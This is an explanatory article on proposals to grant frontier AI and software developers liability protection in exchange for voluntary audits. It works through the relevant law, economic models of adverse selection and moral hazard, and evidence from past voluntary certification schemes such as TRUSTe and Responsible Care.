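# Liability protection in exchange for voluntary audits of frontier AI developers: who would take part?

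## The bargain and where it came from

Liability protection in exchange for voluntary audits is a proposed bargain between governments and technology companies. A company lets an outside examiner check its product or its safety practices, and if it passes, it owes less, or nothing, when the product later harms someone. Economists and lawyers developed the idea for software security, where vendors have long shipped flawed code at little legal risk. Legislators and researchers have since proposed versions of it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because participation is voluntary, the bargain's effect depends heavily on which developers take part.

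### Liability and the ways to limit it

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. In most accident cases the rule is negligence, which requires the injured party (the claimant) to prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken, and that this caused the harm. In 1947 an American court expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) counts the case among the milestones of liability law. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution it skipped, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. For example, a company is negligent if it declines to spend $1 million on a test that would have removed a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, because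 the test would have reduced the expected loss by $5 million.

Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. In American law, this rule differs less from negligence than it sounds. Pell and Dempsey (2024), in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, a podcast interview with a policy adviser at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, review the main theories of liability. A claim about a product's design usually depends on whether the maker passed up a reasonable alternative that would not have cost much more, so a judge or jury still has to decide what was reasonable.

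Software makers have mostly escaped both rules. Their licences disclaim any warranty and leave losses with the user. American courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside product liability, though a few recent rulings have treated it as a product. *Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) points out that another doctrine blocks most claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and nothing physical broke. In the European Union, by contrast, a directive in force since December 2024 makes software, including AI, a product subject to strict liability with no upper limit.

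A safe harbour is a legal rule that waives some of a party's liability if the party meets stated conditions. The strongest waiver is full immunity, which ends the claim altogether. US copyright law gives internet companies this kind of protection for infringing material that their users post, if the companies follow rules such as taking it down when notified. An affirmative defence is weaker because the defendant has to raise it and prove that it met the conditions, which can mean going through much of a lawsuit first. A rebuttable presumption is weaker still. The court assumes that the defendant took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise, but a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption may add little protection.

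Protection can also depend on the amount of money at stake, and two arrangements that sound similar have opposite effects. Suppose the threshold is $100 million and a company causes $1 billion in harm. Under a cap on damages, the company pays the first $100 million and no more. Under a waiver of liability up to $100 million, it is excused from the first $100 million and pays the other $900 million. The cap protects the company against catastrophic claims, while the waiver removes small claims but leaves the company liable for most of the damage from a catastrophe. The choice between them matters a great deal for frontier AI because its worst harms could be very large.

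### What the White House proposed in 2023

Lawyers and engineers had argued over vendor liability for decades; DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveys 123 articles on it. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (March 2023) was the first such strategy from a US administration to take up the idea. Its section on liability for insecure software starts from a market failure, in which vendors ignore known good practice and use their market position to disclaim all responsibility by contract. The Biden administration undertook to work with Congress on a law that would stop powerful vendors from doing this and set higher standards of care for high-risk uses. It also promised "an adaptable safe harbor framework" for companies that "securely develop and maintain their software products and services". The framework was to draw on current best practice,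 such as the secure development guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to change as tools improved.

That passage mentions no audit, examiner, certificate or test that a company could volunteer for. Yet Huang, Biczók and Liu (2024) say the Strategy offers a liability waiver to any software company that voluntarily undergoes and passes a security audit. Their paper, *Incentivizing Secure Software Development*, is a mathematical model of a vendor's choices under repeated audits. Biczók and colleagues repeat the attribution a year later and describe the audit as "government-mandated". The Strategy's text on liability supports neither description. The researchers designed the exchange of an audit for a waiver themselves, building on a looser official promise.

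Under the Strategy's wording, a company could follow good practice, tell no one, and argue in court that it had done so if someone sued. Adding an audit means an examiner settles most of that question before any harm occurs. Bambauer and Teplinsky, two law professors who wrote in response to the Strategy, see three ways to establish that a company has met the conditions: investigation after an incident, self-certification, or outside testing. They judge outside testing the most effective and probably the most expensive, and they warn that keeping auditors independent is hard. They would still let companies choose their own method at first, reasoning that customers would learn something about a product from a company's choice of a rigorous inspection. A company with something to hide would presumably choose the least demanding method, and Bambauer and Teplinsky propose government auditors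 as a fallback if the results prove unreliable.

Steven Lipner, a veteran of Microsoft's secure-development programme, agreed in Lawfare that the costs of insecure software should move from users to vendors, but he thought that requiring vendors to be open about their development practices would achieve this better than tort law.

The administration did not produce a statute. The White House plan for carrying out the Strategy committed officials only to a legal symposium on possible approaches. They held it on 27 March 2024 and planned to consult industry afterwards, according to the White House's *ONCD Aims to Incentivize Secure Coding Practices to Protect All Software Users* (2024).

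Current US cybersecurity policy no longer includes the idea. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on 6 March 2026, contains no shift of liability to software vendors and no safe harbour for secure development. It mentions liability only once, promising to "address liability" in a sentence about streamlining regulation and reducing compliance burdens. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) compares the strategy with its predecessor and finds that it avoids any discussion of increased liability for US companies. The firm also notes that the Trump administration had already removed parts of a January 2025 order tightening security requirements for federal contractors. Biczók and colleagues had expected that order to survive because both parties seemed to support it. The Congressional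 Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy came out without the accompanying action plan that officials had promised. "Address liability" could therefore still come to mean some form of protection.

The 2023 Strategy paired new liability for careless vendors with protection from that liability for careful ones. Without the new liability, the protection may be a weak incentive, because a vendor that can already disclaim its liability by contract has little reason to pay for an audit that would remove it. The same holds for a frontier developer, so whether it would volunteer depends largely on how much liability it faces today.

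### The floor and the ceiling

The most developed version of the bargain, which Dempsey proposed in *Standards for Software Liability* (January 2024), has two separate standards, a floor for the product and a safe harbour for the process. The floor is a list of features that no vendor should ship. In the Pell and Dempsey interview, he gives the examples of default passwords and buffer overflows, in which an attacker feeds a program more data than it has room for to insert malicious code. The list might run to a few dozen items or perhaps a hundred. Vendors know about these mistakes and how to avoid them, so a vendor whose product contains one would be liable almost automatically if harm follows.

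For the many flaws that are subtler than that, Dempsey would borrow the design-defect test from product liability but limit it. A vendor that had followed sound development practices would be protected from liability for unexpected, hard-to-detect flaws that got through anyway. He does not think good process should be enough by itself, because existing frameworks let a developer define its own risks and then document how it addressed them, and a developer that understates the risks can also understate the safeguards it needs. He also wants the standards to be measurable in advance, because leaving judges and juries to define reasonable security case by case would take decades.

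Biczók and colleagues attach an audit to each half. The product audit checks for what security engineers call unforgivable vulnerabilities, weaknesses that are trivial to find and keep recurring. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has proposed identifying them by scoring how easy each weakness is to fix, based on the fix's cost, familiarity and technical feasibility. A weakness counts as unforgivable if the fix is easy. The process audit looks at how the company builds software, and could borrow from Microsoft's ten-practice development cycle. A federal office, probably in the Department of Commerce, would issue the certificates. Each would carry a version number because the audit would change over time.

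| Product audit (floor) | Process audit (ceiling) | Result for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Waiver or capped liability; the user carries most of the remaining risk |
| Pass | Fail or skip | Exposure to claims for a large share of the harm, or all of it |
| Fail | Any result | No certificate, however good the process |

Biczók and colleagues do not specify the size of the waiver. They write that passing an audit frees the vendor from liability "up to some upper limit", which, read literally, leaves the vendor exposed to the largest losses. Elsewhere they describe the reward as "liability waiver or capped liability", which may protect the vendor from those losses.

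The penalty for failing an audit affects participation as much as the reward does. Participation would be voluntary, except perhaps at the floor, but software that fails an audit "should not be allowed to be released". If the floor is voluntary too, a vendor unsure whether its product would pass can avoid the risk of losing the right to sell it by not applying. The rule would therefore discourage some weak applicants, including some that might have improved.

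Biczók and colleagues apply the design to CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines and cost large US companies about $5.4 billion. The update required 21 inputs, but the existing code supplied only 20. Several rounds of testing missed the mismatch, and CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once without first trying it on a few. Delta Air Lines, which lost an estimated $500 million, sued. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, citing a limit on liability in its contract. Biczók and colleagues argue that thorough testing would have paid for itself under the proposed rules, because a company that skipped or failed the process audit would have faced full responsibility. The argument depends on an auditor catching the gaps in testing and release. If CrowdStrike had passed the audit and then shipped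 the same update, it could have cited its certificate in its defense against Delta, as it did the contract.

Bambauer and Teplinsky call their similar pair of rules the shield and the sword, and are franker about how the shield could fail. If its requirements are too lax, vendors can gain immunity while selling poorly secured code. Even if the requirements are decent, a protected company has little reason to exceed them. Economists call this moral hazard, where a party takes less care because it no longer bears the cost of harm. Bambauer and Teplinsky would limit these problems by setting high requirements and granting immunity issue by issue, so that good practice in one part of a program does not excuse bad practice in another.

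### AI as a kind of software

Biczók and colleagues briefly extend their design to AI near the end of their paper. They argue that AI should first be treated as "no more or less than a particular type of software". A separate regime would require distinguishing AI from other software, which would be hard because an AI product depends on a long chain of ordinary programs for collecting data, filtering it and processing the results. They also acknowledge that AI liability needs separate treatment, and leave that to future work.

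This is a persuasive argument against exempting AI from whatever rules govern software, but it does less to show that the floor and the ceiling would work for a frontier model. The floor depends on a list of familiar mistakes with familiar fixes. Biczók and colleagues cite the lawsuit over a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide, allegedly after encouragement from a chatbot, and no entry in a list of coding errors corresponds to that. A developer can delete a default password but has no equally simple way to guarantee how a model will behave in millions of different conversations. Biczók and colleagues also list as an open problem for software whether a certified product is supposed to be safe for every use, which is even harder to answer for a model that people use for almost everything.

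The process half carries over more easily, since an auditor can check whether a developer tested its model and acted on the results. But a safe harbour based on process alone has the weakness Dempsey identified, that a developer can understate its own risks. There is also no settled technical standard to fall back on. Choi's *NIST's Software Un-Standards* describes how hopes of a "quick-fix" for software liability revived after the government gave NIST the job of writing AI safety guidelines. Under this fix, following NIST's standards would count as reasonable care. Several AI bills instead have private bodies check developers, and offer developers protection in court in return.

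### Three companies with the same certificate

An offer of this kind could have three different results, whoever does the checking. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the waiver would save a typical developer $50 million in expected liability. Company A already meets the standard, so it pays the audit fee, changes nothing and receives the protection. This is windfall participation. Company B would need $30 million of safety work to pass, and it does the work because the waiver is worth more. Companies like B are the reason to have the policy. They are marginal developers, which would not have met the standard unprompted but improve to win the waiver.

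Company C is more dangerous than A or B, so protection is worth more to it, say $200 million. Making its model safe would cost $300 million, but it can pass a weak audit with $5 million of documentation. Adverse selection occurs if the scheme draws mainly companies like C because its organiser cannot tell which applicants are risky. A, B and C all receive the same certificate, so counting participants does not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires knowing what each company would have done without the offer and what the auditor was able to detect.

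## What formal models say about who joins

Once a company has received an offer, nobody can observe what it would have done without the offer. Economists instead use formal models, in which they assume what each company knows, what it wants and what its choices cost, then work out which choice is best for it. They can use a model to identify which facts about audits and lawsuits would decide who joins, but not to prove that real developers would behave this way.

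### A vendor facing repeated audits

In the model by Huang and colleagues, a vendor that opts in goes through a series of audits. At each stage it either quits or stays and invests more in security. They find that the vendor's best strategy is never to quit, and to invest either all at once ("one-and-done") or in steps from stage to stage ("incremental").

Sunk costs are probably part of the explanation. A vendor can't recover the money it has spent on security by quitting, and that spending has presumably brought its product closer to passing. If the vendor thought the first attempt was worthwhile, it will usually think the next one is too, unless the failure revealed that its product was much worse than it had believed.

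Huang and colleagues also compare the waiver to an insurance policy. The vendor pays a known cost now to avoid an uncertain and possibly much larger one later, which changes how it perceives its risk. The comparison fits the vendor's finances but works less well for everyone else, because an insurer compensates the injured party, whereas a waiver leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. An insurer also tries to charge riskier customers more, while an audit may cost a risky vendor no more than a safe one.

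They recommend that audits be highly accurate and less strict. Strictness is how high the standard is, and accuracy is how reliably the auditor can tell which products meet it. A strict but inaccurate audit fails many good products, so a vendor gets little return on its security work. An accurate audit with a moderate standard rewards that work more dependably.

The result about never quitting applies to vendors that have already opted in, so the model explains what a vendor does inside the scheme much better than it explains which vendors enter it. Biczók and colleagues say that today's audit industry lacks an incentive to volunteer, a standard process and an accepted auditing authority.

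### A condition for joining

A short calculation can fill part of that gap. Take a developer that does not yet meet the audit standard, and define:

- L, its expected liability if it changes nothing
- L′, its expected liability after upgrading to the standard
- U, the cost of the upgrade
- A, the cost of the audit, including the cost of disclosing secrets to the examiner
- q, the chance that it passes after upgrading
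- w, the share of its liability that the waiver removes

If the developer stays out and changes nothing, it expects to pay L. If it upgrades and joins, it pays U and A, and it still faces L′, less a waiver worth q × w × L′ on average. Joining is cheaper if

U + A + L′ − (q × w × L′) < L

which rearranges to

(L − L′) + (q × w × L′) > A + U.

The left side is the benefit of joining, which consists of the liability the upgrade prevents and the liability the waiver removes. The right side is the cost.

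The developer can get the first part of the benefit, L − L′, by upgrading without joining the scheme. If L − L′ is larger than U, it would upgrade anyway, and a waiver would only reward it for doing so. The offer changes its conduct only if U is larger than L − L′ but smaller than L − L′ + (q × w × L′) − A. Marginal developers fall in this range, whose width is the expected value of the waiver minus the cost of the audit. A costly audit or a small waiver can eliminate the range.

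The table applies the condition to three developers, using invented figures in millions of dollars. The audit costs 10, the waiver removes 80% of liability, and for now the auditor never passes a developer that falls short of the standard.

| Developer | L | L′ | U | q | Benefit | Cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.95 | 15.2 | 10 | Joins unchanged |
| Marginal | 35 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 29.4 | 28 | Upgrades and joins |
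| Careless | 50 | 20 | 60 | 0.70 | 41.2 | 70 | Stays out |

This is close to the best result a voluntary scheme could achieve. The careful developer gets protection for safety work it would have done anyway. The marginal developer does $18 million of safety work it would not otherwise have done, since the work alone would have saved it only $15 million. The careless developer remains fully liable.

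This good result is fragile, however, because the marginal developer's net gain from joining is only $1.4 million. If a stricter audit cut its chance of passing from 90% to 80%, the benefit would fall to $27.8 million, less than the cost of joining, and it would stay out. The careful developer would still apply as long as its own chance of passing was at least about 63%. A stricter audit can therefore drive away the developers it was meant to improve while the careful developer still gets its windfall, which fits the advice from Huang and colleagues. But upgrading to meet a lower standard prevents less harm.

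The condition also assumes that a developer cares only about averages. A developer that fears a ruinous lawsuit would value the waiver at more than q × w × L′, for the same reason that people buy insurance. But a developer that already has liability insurance needs the waiver less.

### When careless developers can pass

Suppose the auditor now passes unimproved developers half the time. The careless developer can pay $10 million for a 50% chance of removing 80% of its $50 million liability. That chance is worth $20 million, so the developer joins without improving its safety. For the marginal developer, the same chance is worth $14 million, a net gain of $4 million. It would net only $1.4 million by upgrading, so it cancels the upgrade. All three developers join, and the offer produces no safety work.

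A careless developer applies once its chance of passing the audit exceeds 25%, and the scheme starts to do harm at that point. The marginal developer keeps upgrading until that chance reaches about 41%. Between 25% and 41%, the scheme improves the marginal developer but also shields the careless one from liability.

A weak audit can prevent safety work that ordinary liability would have produced. A developer might have the same liabilities as the careless one, $50 million before upgrading and $20 million after, but an upgrade cost of only $25 million. With no scheme, it upgrades, because doing so cuts its liability by $30 million. With the weak audit available, it applies without upgrading, because its total expected cost is then $40 million, compared with $45 million if it upgrades and stays out, and $43.8 million if it upgrades and joins with a 70% chance of passing.

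This is adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof described using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers do not, so buyers will pay only an average price, and owners of good cars withdraw. Slides from a 2023 talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference, apply the idea to software, treating insecure products as lemons and secure ones as peaches. A liability waiver leads to adverse selection only if risky developers gain more from protection than safe ones do and the auditor mistakenly passes enough of them to make applying worthwhile.

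Raising the joining fee does not keep harmful firms out if firms can pay for only a small share of the harm they cause. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, study an online platform that wants to admit only safe firms. Harmful firms earn more from each interaction with a user but also do more damage. As an invented example, suppose a harmful firm earns $10 per interaction and causes $12 of expected harm, while a safe firm earns $6 and causes $1. If both pay for all the harm they do, the harmful firm loses $2 per interaction and stays away without any screening. If both have so few assets that they pay for only a quarter of it, the harmful firm keeps $7 and the safe one $5.75. Any fee high enough to keep out the harmful firm would also keep out the safe one, so the platform has to find harmful firms by auditing.

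In Hua and Spier's model, full liability separates harmful firms from the others because it costs harmful firms more. A waiver removes that difference and makes membership most valuable to the firms that would otherwise pay the most. In the worked example with the weak audit, raising the audit's cost from $10 million to $16 million would drive out the careful and marginal developers and leave only the careless one.

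A penalty for failing screens applicants better than a higher fee, because it falls mainly on those likely to fail. Biczók and colleagues propose a severe one, a ban on releasing the software. If failing the weak audit costs a developer $25 million, the careless developer, which fails half the time, no longer applies. But the marginal developer also stays out, because even a 10% risk of the penalty wipes out its small gain from upgrading, so only the careful developer remains. If the cost of the audit is then cut to $5 million, perhaps with a public subsidy, and the penalty is raised to $40 million, the careful developer joins, the marginal one upgrades and joins, and the careless one stays out, even though the auditor is no better than before. This works only if improved developers pass much more often than unimproved ones, and if a developer that fails cannot avoid the penalty.

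### When claimants cannot collect

The examples so far assume that courts would enforce all of the liability. If the audit is accurate again but claimants can enforce only a quarter of each developer's liability, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to a particular model, none of the three developers joins. The careful developer would get a waiver worth $3.8 million for a $10 million audit. The marginal developer would gain about $7.4 million at a cost of $28 million, and the careless one would gain $10.3 million at a cost of $70 million.

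As the enforceable share of liability falls, the marginal developer drops out first, at about 95%, while the careful one stays until about 66%. Between those levels, the scheme has a participant but changes nothing. With the weak audit, at an enforceable share of 60%, only the careless developer still finds the waiver worth the fee. The exact thresholds depend on the invented figures, but the cause is more general. The audit and the upgrade cost the same however weak the courts are, while the waiver's value shrinks in proportion to the liability it removes. The developer with the largest liability can therefore be the last to drop out.

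### Care after the certificate

In the worked example, a developer that passes the audit keeps only a fifth of its liability, so it has only a fifth of its former financial reason to be careful. Suppose it could avoid $10 million in expected liability by spending $3 million a year on monitoring its model for misuse. That spending is worthwhile before the audit, but with the waiver it saves the developer only $2 million, so the developer does better by stopping. This moral hazard arises if the waiver continues after the developer becomes less careful and nobody is likely to notice. A smaller waiver would reduce the problem, as would ending protection when the developer stops doing what earned it.

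Repeat audits are the obvious remedy, but they have to be frequent enough. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) gives a formula for when they are not. Let g be what a firm gains by breaking the rules in one period, f the fine, d the chance that an audit catches a violation, and δ the weight the firm gives to the next period compared with this one. The firm is better off breaking the rules, whatever it expects to happen later, if it thinks the chance of an audit now is below

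g(1 − δ) ÷ d[g + (1 − δ)f].

With a gain of 1, a fine of 4, an 80% chance of detection and a δ of 0.9, the threshold is about 9%. A tenfold increase in the fine lowers it to 2.5%, so heavy penalties can partly make up for rare audits. For a certified developer, the main penalty might be losing the waiver, which is a weak threat if the waiver was worth little.

The paper's main theorem concerns an inspector that may be unable to carry out audits. Each time an expected audit doesn't happen, the firm thinks it more likely that the inspector can't audit, and after enough missed audits the firm breaks the rules. A certification body that skipped its follow-up visits could therefore lose its influence even over developers that had complied in good faith.

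Some designs make protection depend on how a developer responds to the problems it finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours modelled on rules under which a company can receive reduced penalties or immunity if it discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith cases can be excluded. A developer that found a dangerous flaw and ignored it would therefore stay liable, which removes one of the worst forms of moral hazard. The design works only if someone can later establish what the developer knew and when.

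Insurance can create moral hazard even without a waiver. Woods, a lecturer in cyber security at the University of Edinburgh, warned in 2024 that software vendors might pass the cost of new liability to insurers without changing how they build software. If AI developers already do this, insurance has already weakened their incentive to be careful, so a waiver weakens it less than the worked example suggests. How much less depends on whether insurers charge careless developers more.

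Even an audit that recurs on schedule may cover only part of what matters. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses separately how open to make its system to inspection and how much to do to prevent harm. Its customers, companies that build the AI into their own operations, require a minimum level of openness before they buy. The vendor provides only that minimum, because more openness would cost money and make it easier for a regulator to penalise it. It then chooses how much safety work to do based on how likely anyone is to produce evidence against it. If that likelihood is low, the vendor does too little safety work while appearing compliant.

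In the model's numerical example, the chance of harm without any safety work is 60%, and the socially best choice is to eliminate it. If customers find it very hard to switch vendors, they have little use for evidence of problems and hardly monitor. The vendor then does enough safety work to reduce the chance of harm to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers this to 27%, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero.

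Burnat and Davidson also show that making a vendor liable for harm, whatever an inspection found, leads it to do more safety work even if outsiders can verify very little. A waiver based on a weak audit would remove this incentive. This is a strong objection to the bargain if developers control most of the evidence that auditors see. The objection is weaker if auditors have independent access, or if victims could not have enforced the liability anyway.

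### When staying out looks suspicious

A certificate may have value beyond protection from liability. If customers, investors and insurers know that a careful developer would pass the audit, they may wonder why another developer has not taken it. A developer that stays out then loses business, even if it is never sued. Economists call this signalling, and it can draw in developers that the waiver alone would not.

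Let S be the value of the business that a developer loses by having no certificate. Upgrading and passing avoids that loss, so the benefit side of the joining condition grows by q × S. In the earlier case with an accurate audit and only a quarter of liability enforceable, nobody joined. If S is $7 million, the careful developer joins. The developers still outside the scheme are then worse on average, so they attract more suspicion and S rises. At $25 million, the marginal developer upgrades and joins too. The careless one would join only if S exceeded about $85 million. In theory, this process can continue until only the worst developers remain outside, a result known as unravelling.

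Whether outsiders should be suspicious of developers without a certificate depends on the audit. Suppose there are equal numbers of the three kinds of developer and liability is again fully enforceable. Under the accurate audit, suspicion is justified, because every certified developer meets the standard and about 87% of those without a certificate are careless. Under the weak audit, all three kinds apply, and slightly more than half of the certified developers fall short of the standard.

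Signalling can also make a weak audit more harmful. When S is $25 million and only a quarter of liability is enforceable, the careless developer has enough reason to take the audit without improving and hope to pass, though the waiver alone would not have been enough. Burnat and Davidson connect their model to earlier work by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole on corporate social responsibility. If an audience judges a company only by what it can see, the company may put its effort into that and neglect the rest.

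Several other conditions have to hold. Customers must know who has a certificate, care about it, and be able to switch developers. A company that has built its operations around one AI model may find it hard to switch, which keeps S small. There must also be few innocent reasons for staying out. If many careful developers refuse because they fear leaks of trade secrets, customers can infer little from a refusal. Finally, some developers must volunteer first, because staying out looks suspicious only once others have joined.

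### Keeping liability on top of the standard

The usual alternative to offering liability protection in exchange for compliance is to impose both liability and regulation. In his classic paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identifies four factors that help determine which of the two works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well if companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, since the threat of paying makes them use that knowledge. It works badly if they could not pay for the damage they might cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue.

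*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives a mathematical model of how the two policies affect spending on care. Each party chooses how much to spend, and more care makes an accident less likely. Parties differ in how much harm an accident would cause. Each party knows how much harm it would cause, but the regulator knows only the overall distribution, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Under regulation alone, low-risk parties spend too much on care and high-risk parties too little. Under liability alone, all parties spend too little if their assets are less than the harm or if they might escape a lawsuit, although riskier parties generally still spend more. When the two are combined, the standard sets a minimum and liability leads the riskier parties to exceed it.

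In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best policy combines liability with a lower standard of $70, and most parties choose to spend more than the standard requires. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, the best standard rises to $76. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard returns to $86.12.

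Shavell's numbers can be used to estimate the effect of a safe harbour, although he did not model one. In the case with the $70 standard, the riskiest party would cause $100,000 of harm in an accident. Liability leads it to spend about $89 on care, and its chance of an accident is about 1 in 7,200. If meeting the standard ended its liability, it would spend only the required $70, and the chance would rise to about 1 in 1,100. The regulator could respond by raising the standard to $86.12. The riskiest party's chance of an accident would then be about 1 in 5,500, still higher than under liability, and a party that could cause only $10,000 of harm would have to spend $86 when $69 would be sensible.

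A standard that replaces liability has to be higher than one that works alongside it, which conflicts with the advice to make audits less strict to attract developers who are undecided about joining. Huang and colleagues ask what keeps a vendor investing, whereas Shavell asks what minimises the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The designer of a safe harbour has to achieve both goals, which may not be possible.

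In the worked example, the marginal developer spends $18 million to reduce its expected liability by $15 million. If that liability covered all the harm the developer might cause, the upgrade would cost more than the harm it prevented. The bargain therefore makes sense only if developers do not already pay for all the harm they cause. If victims can recover only half of their losses, for example, the same $18 million upgrade prevents $30 million of harm. But the less victims can recover, the less a developer will pay to be free of their claims. The scheme can therefore work only if liability is too weak to make developers take enough care but still strong enough that they want protection from it.

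Shavell's argument for using both regulation and liability holds if companies know things about their own risks that the regulator does not, and if lawsuits are a real but imperfect threat. It also assumes that the regulator can make everyone meet the standard. A legislature that cannot pass a compulsory standard for AI developers may have to choose between a voluntary scheme and liability alone, and Shavell's model does not cover that choice.

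The best theoretical case for immunity is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms whose activity benefits society more than it benefits the firms, such as a company developing a new drug. Only the unsafe firms need to take extra precautions, but after an accident, a court may wrongly decide that a safe firm should have taken them too. The risk of being wrongly held liable discourages safe firms from operating. A regulator can encourage them to operate by identifying them in advance and limiting their liability.

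Schwartzstein and Shleifer attach strict conditions to this. Immunity has no purpose if firms already capture the full benefit of their activity, because ordinary strict liability then gives the right result. The regulator also adds nothing if courts seldom make such mistakes. Finally, the regulator must be accurate enough that safe firms make up a large share of those it classifies as safe and a small share of the rest. If 60% of firms are safe, a regulator that misjudges 10% of safe firms and 10% of unsafe ones produces a "safe" group that is 93% safe. With error rates of 40%, that share falls to 69%.

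In the model, the regulator classifies every firm, so the question of who volunteers does not arise. In a voluntary scheme, the applicants may be riskier than the industry as a whole. This adverse selection would make a certificate less reliable even if the auditor were just as accurate. If only 30% of applicants were safe, the regulator with the 10% error rate would produce a "safe" group that was 79% safe instead of 93%.

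Schwartzstein and Shleifer favour full immunity if an unsafe firm that the regulator wrongly clears would still do more good than harm without precautions. If it would do more harm than good, they favour reduced damages, set low enough not to deter safe firms. They suggest that immunity might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aircraft. In an AI example with invented numbers, a model brings society $1 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing an accident. If the accident would cost $50 billion, the expected harm is $500 million and full immunity could be justified. If it would cost $500 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion and the developer should remain partly liable.

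Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, reaches a similar conclusion for software through a different argument. Lam finds that a provider liable for all damage invests too little in preventing attacks and too much in controlling the damage afterwards. A well-chosen minimum standard combined with partial liability can correct both errors.

A partial waiver preserves more of a developer's reason to be careful but offers a smaller reward for joining. In the worked example with the accurate audit and fully enforceable liability, the careful developer joins if the waiver removes more than about 53% of its liability, while the marginal developer needs more than 72%. With a 60% waiver, the careful developer would therefore join without having to change anything, and the marginal developer, which would have improved, would stay out.

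## Who joins voluntary certification when no immunity is offered

Companies have volunteered for certification for decades to improve their reputations, and researchers have compared those that joined with those that did not. Researchers can use these comparisons to test part of what the models predict, by checking whether riskier companies join more often (adverse selection). It is harder to tell whether joining changed anything, because the companies that joined may already have been different.

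### Privacy seals for websites

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from private certifiers to reassure visitors. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such certifiers as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seals identified safer sites.

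Edelman measured the quality of about half a million of the web's most popular sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. By these tests, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap remained when he controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

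In his figures, about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. This is clear adverse selection, yet almost 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy. A scheme can disproportionately attract bad applicants even if most of its members would have behaved well anyway.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. The share of its members that failed SiteAdvisor's tests rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006, though Edelman had no old measurements and had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites then exploited.

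TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both accounts could be true. Edelman compared sites at one point in time, so he could not tell whether certification had improved sites that were still worse than average. SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. But a visitor who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct would have been misled.

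A competing seal, BBBOnLine, had a stricter process. Its staff evaluated applicants in detail, and each applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, but the sample was too small for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine was also much less popular. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

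### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year, with no outside check, and during the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

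In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies and had to report their toxic emissions under US law. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies were more likely to be members if their emissions were higher than expected or if they were in dirtier parts of the industry. Large companies, well-known companies and those that focused on chemicals were also more likely to be members, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

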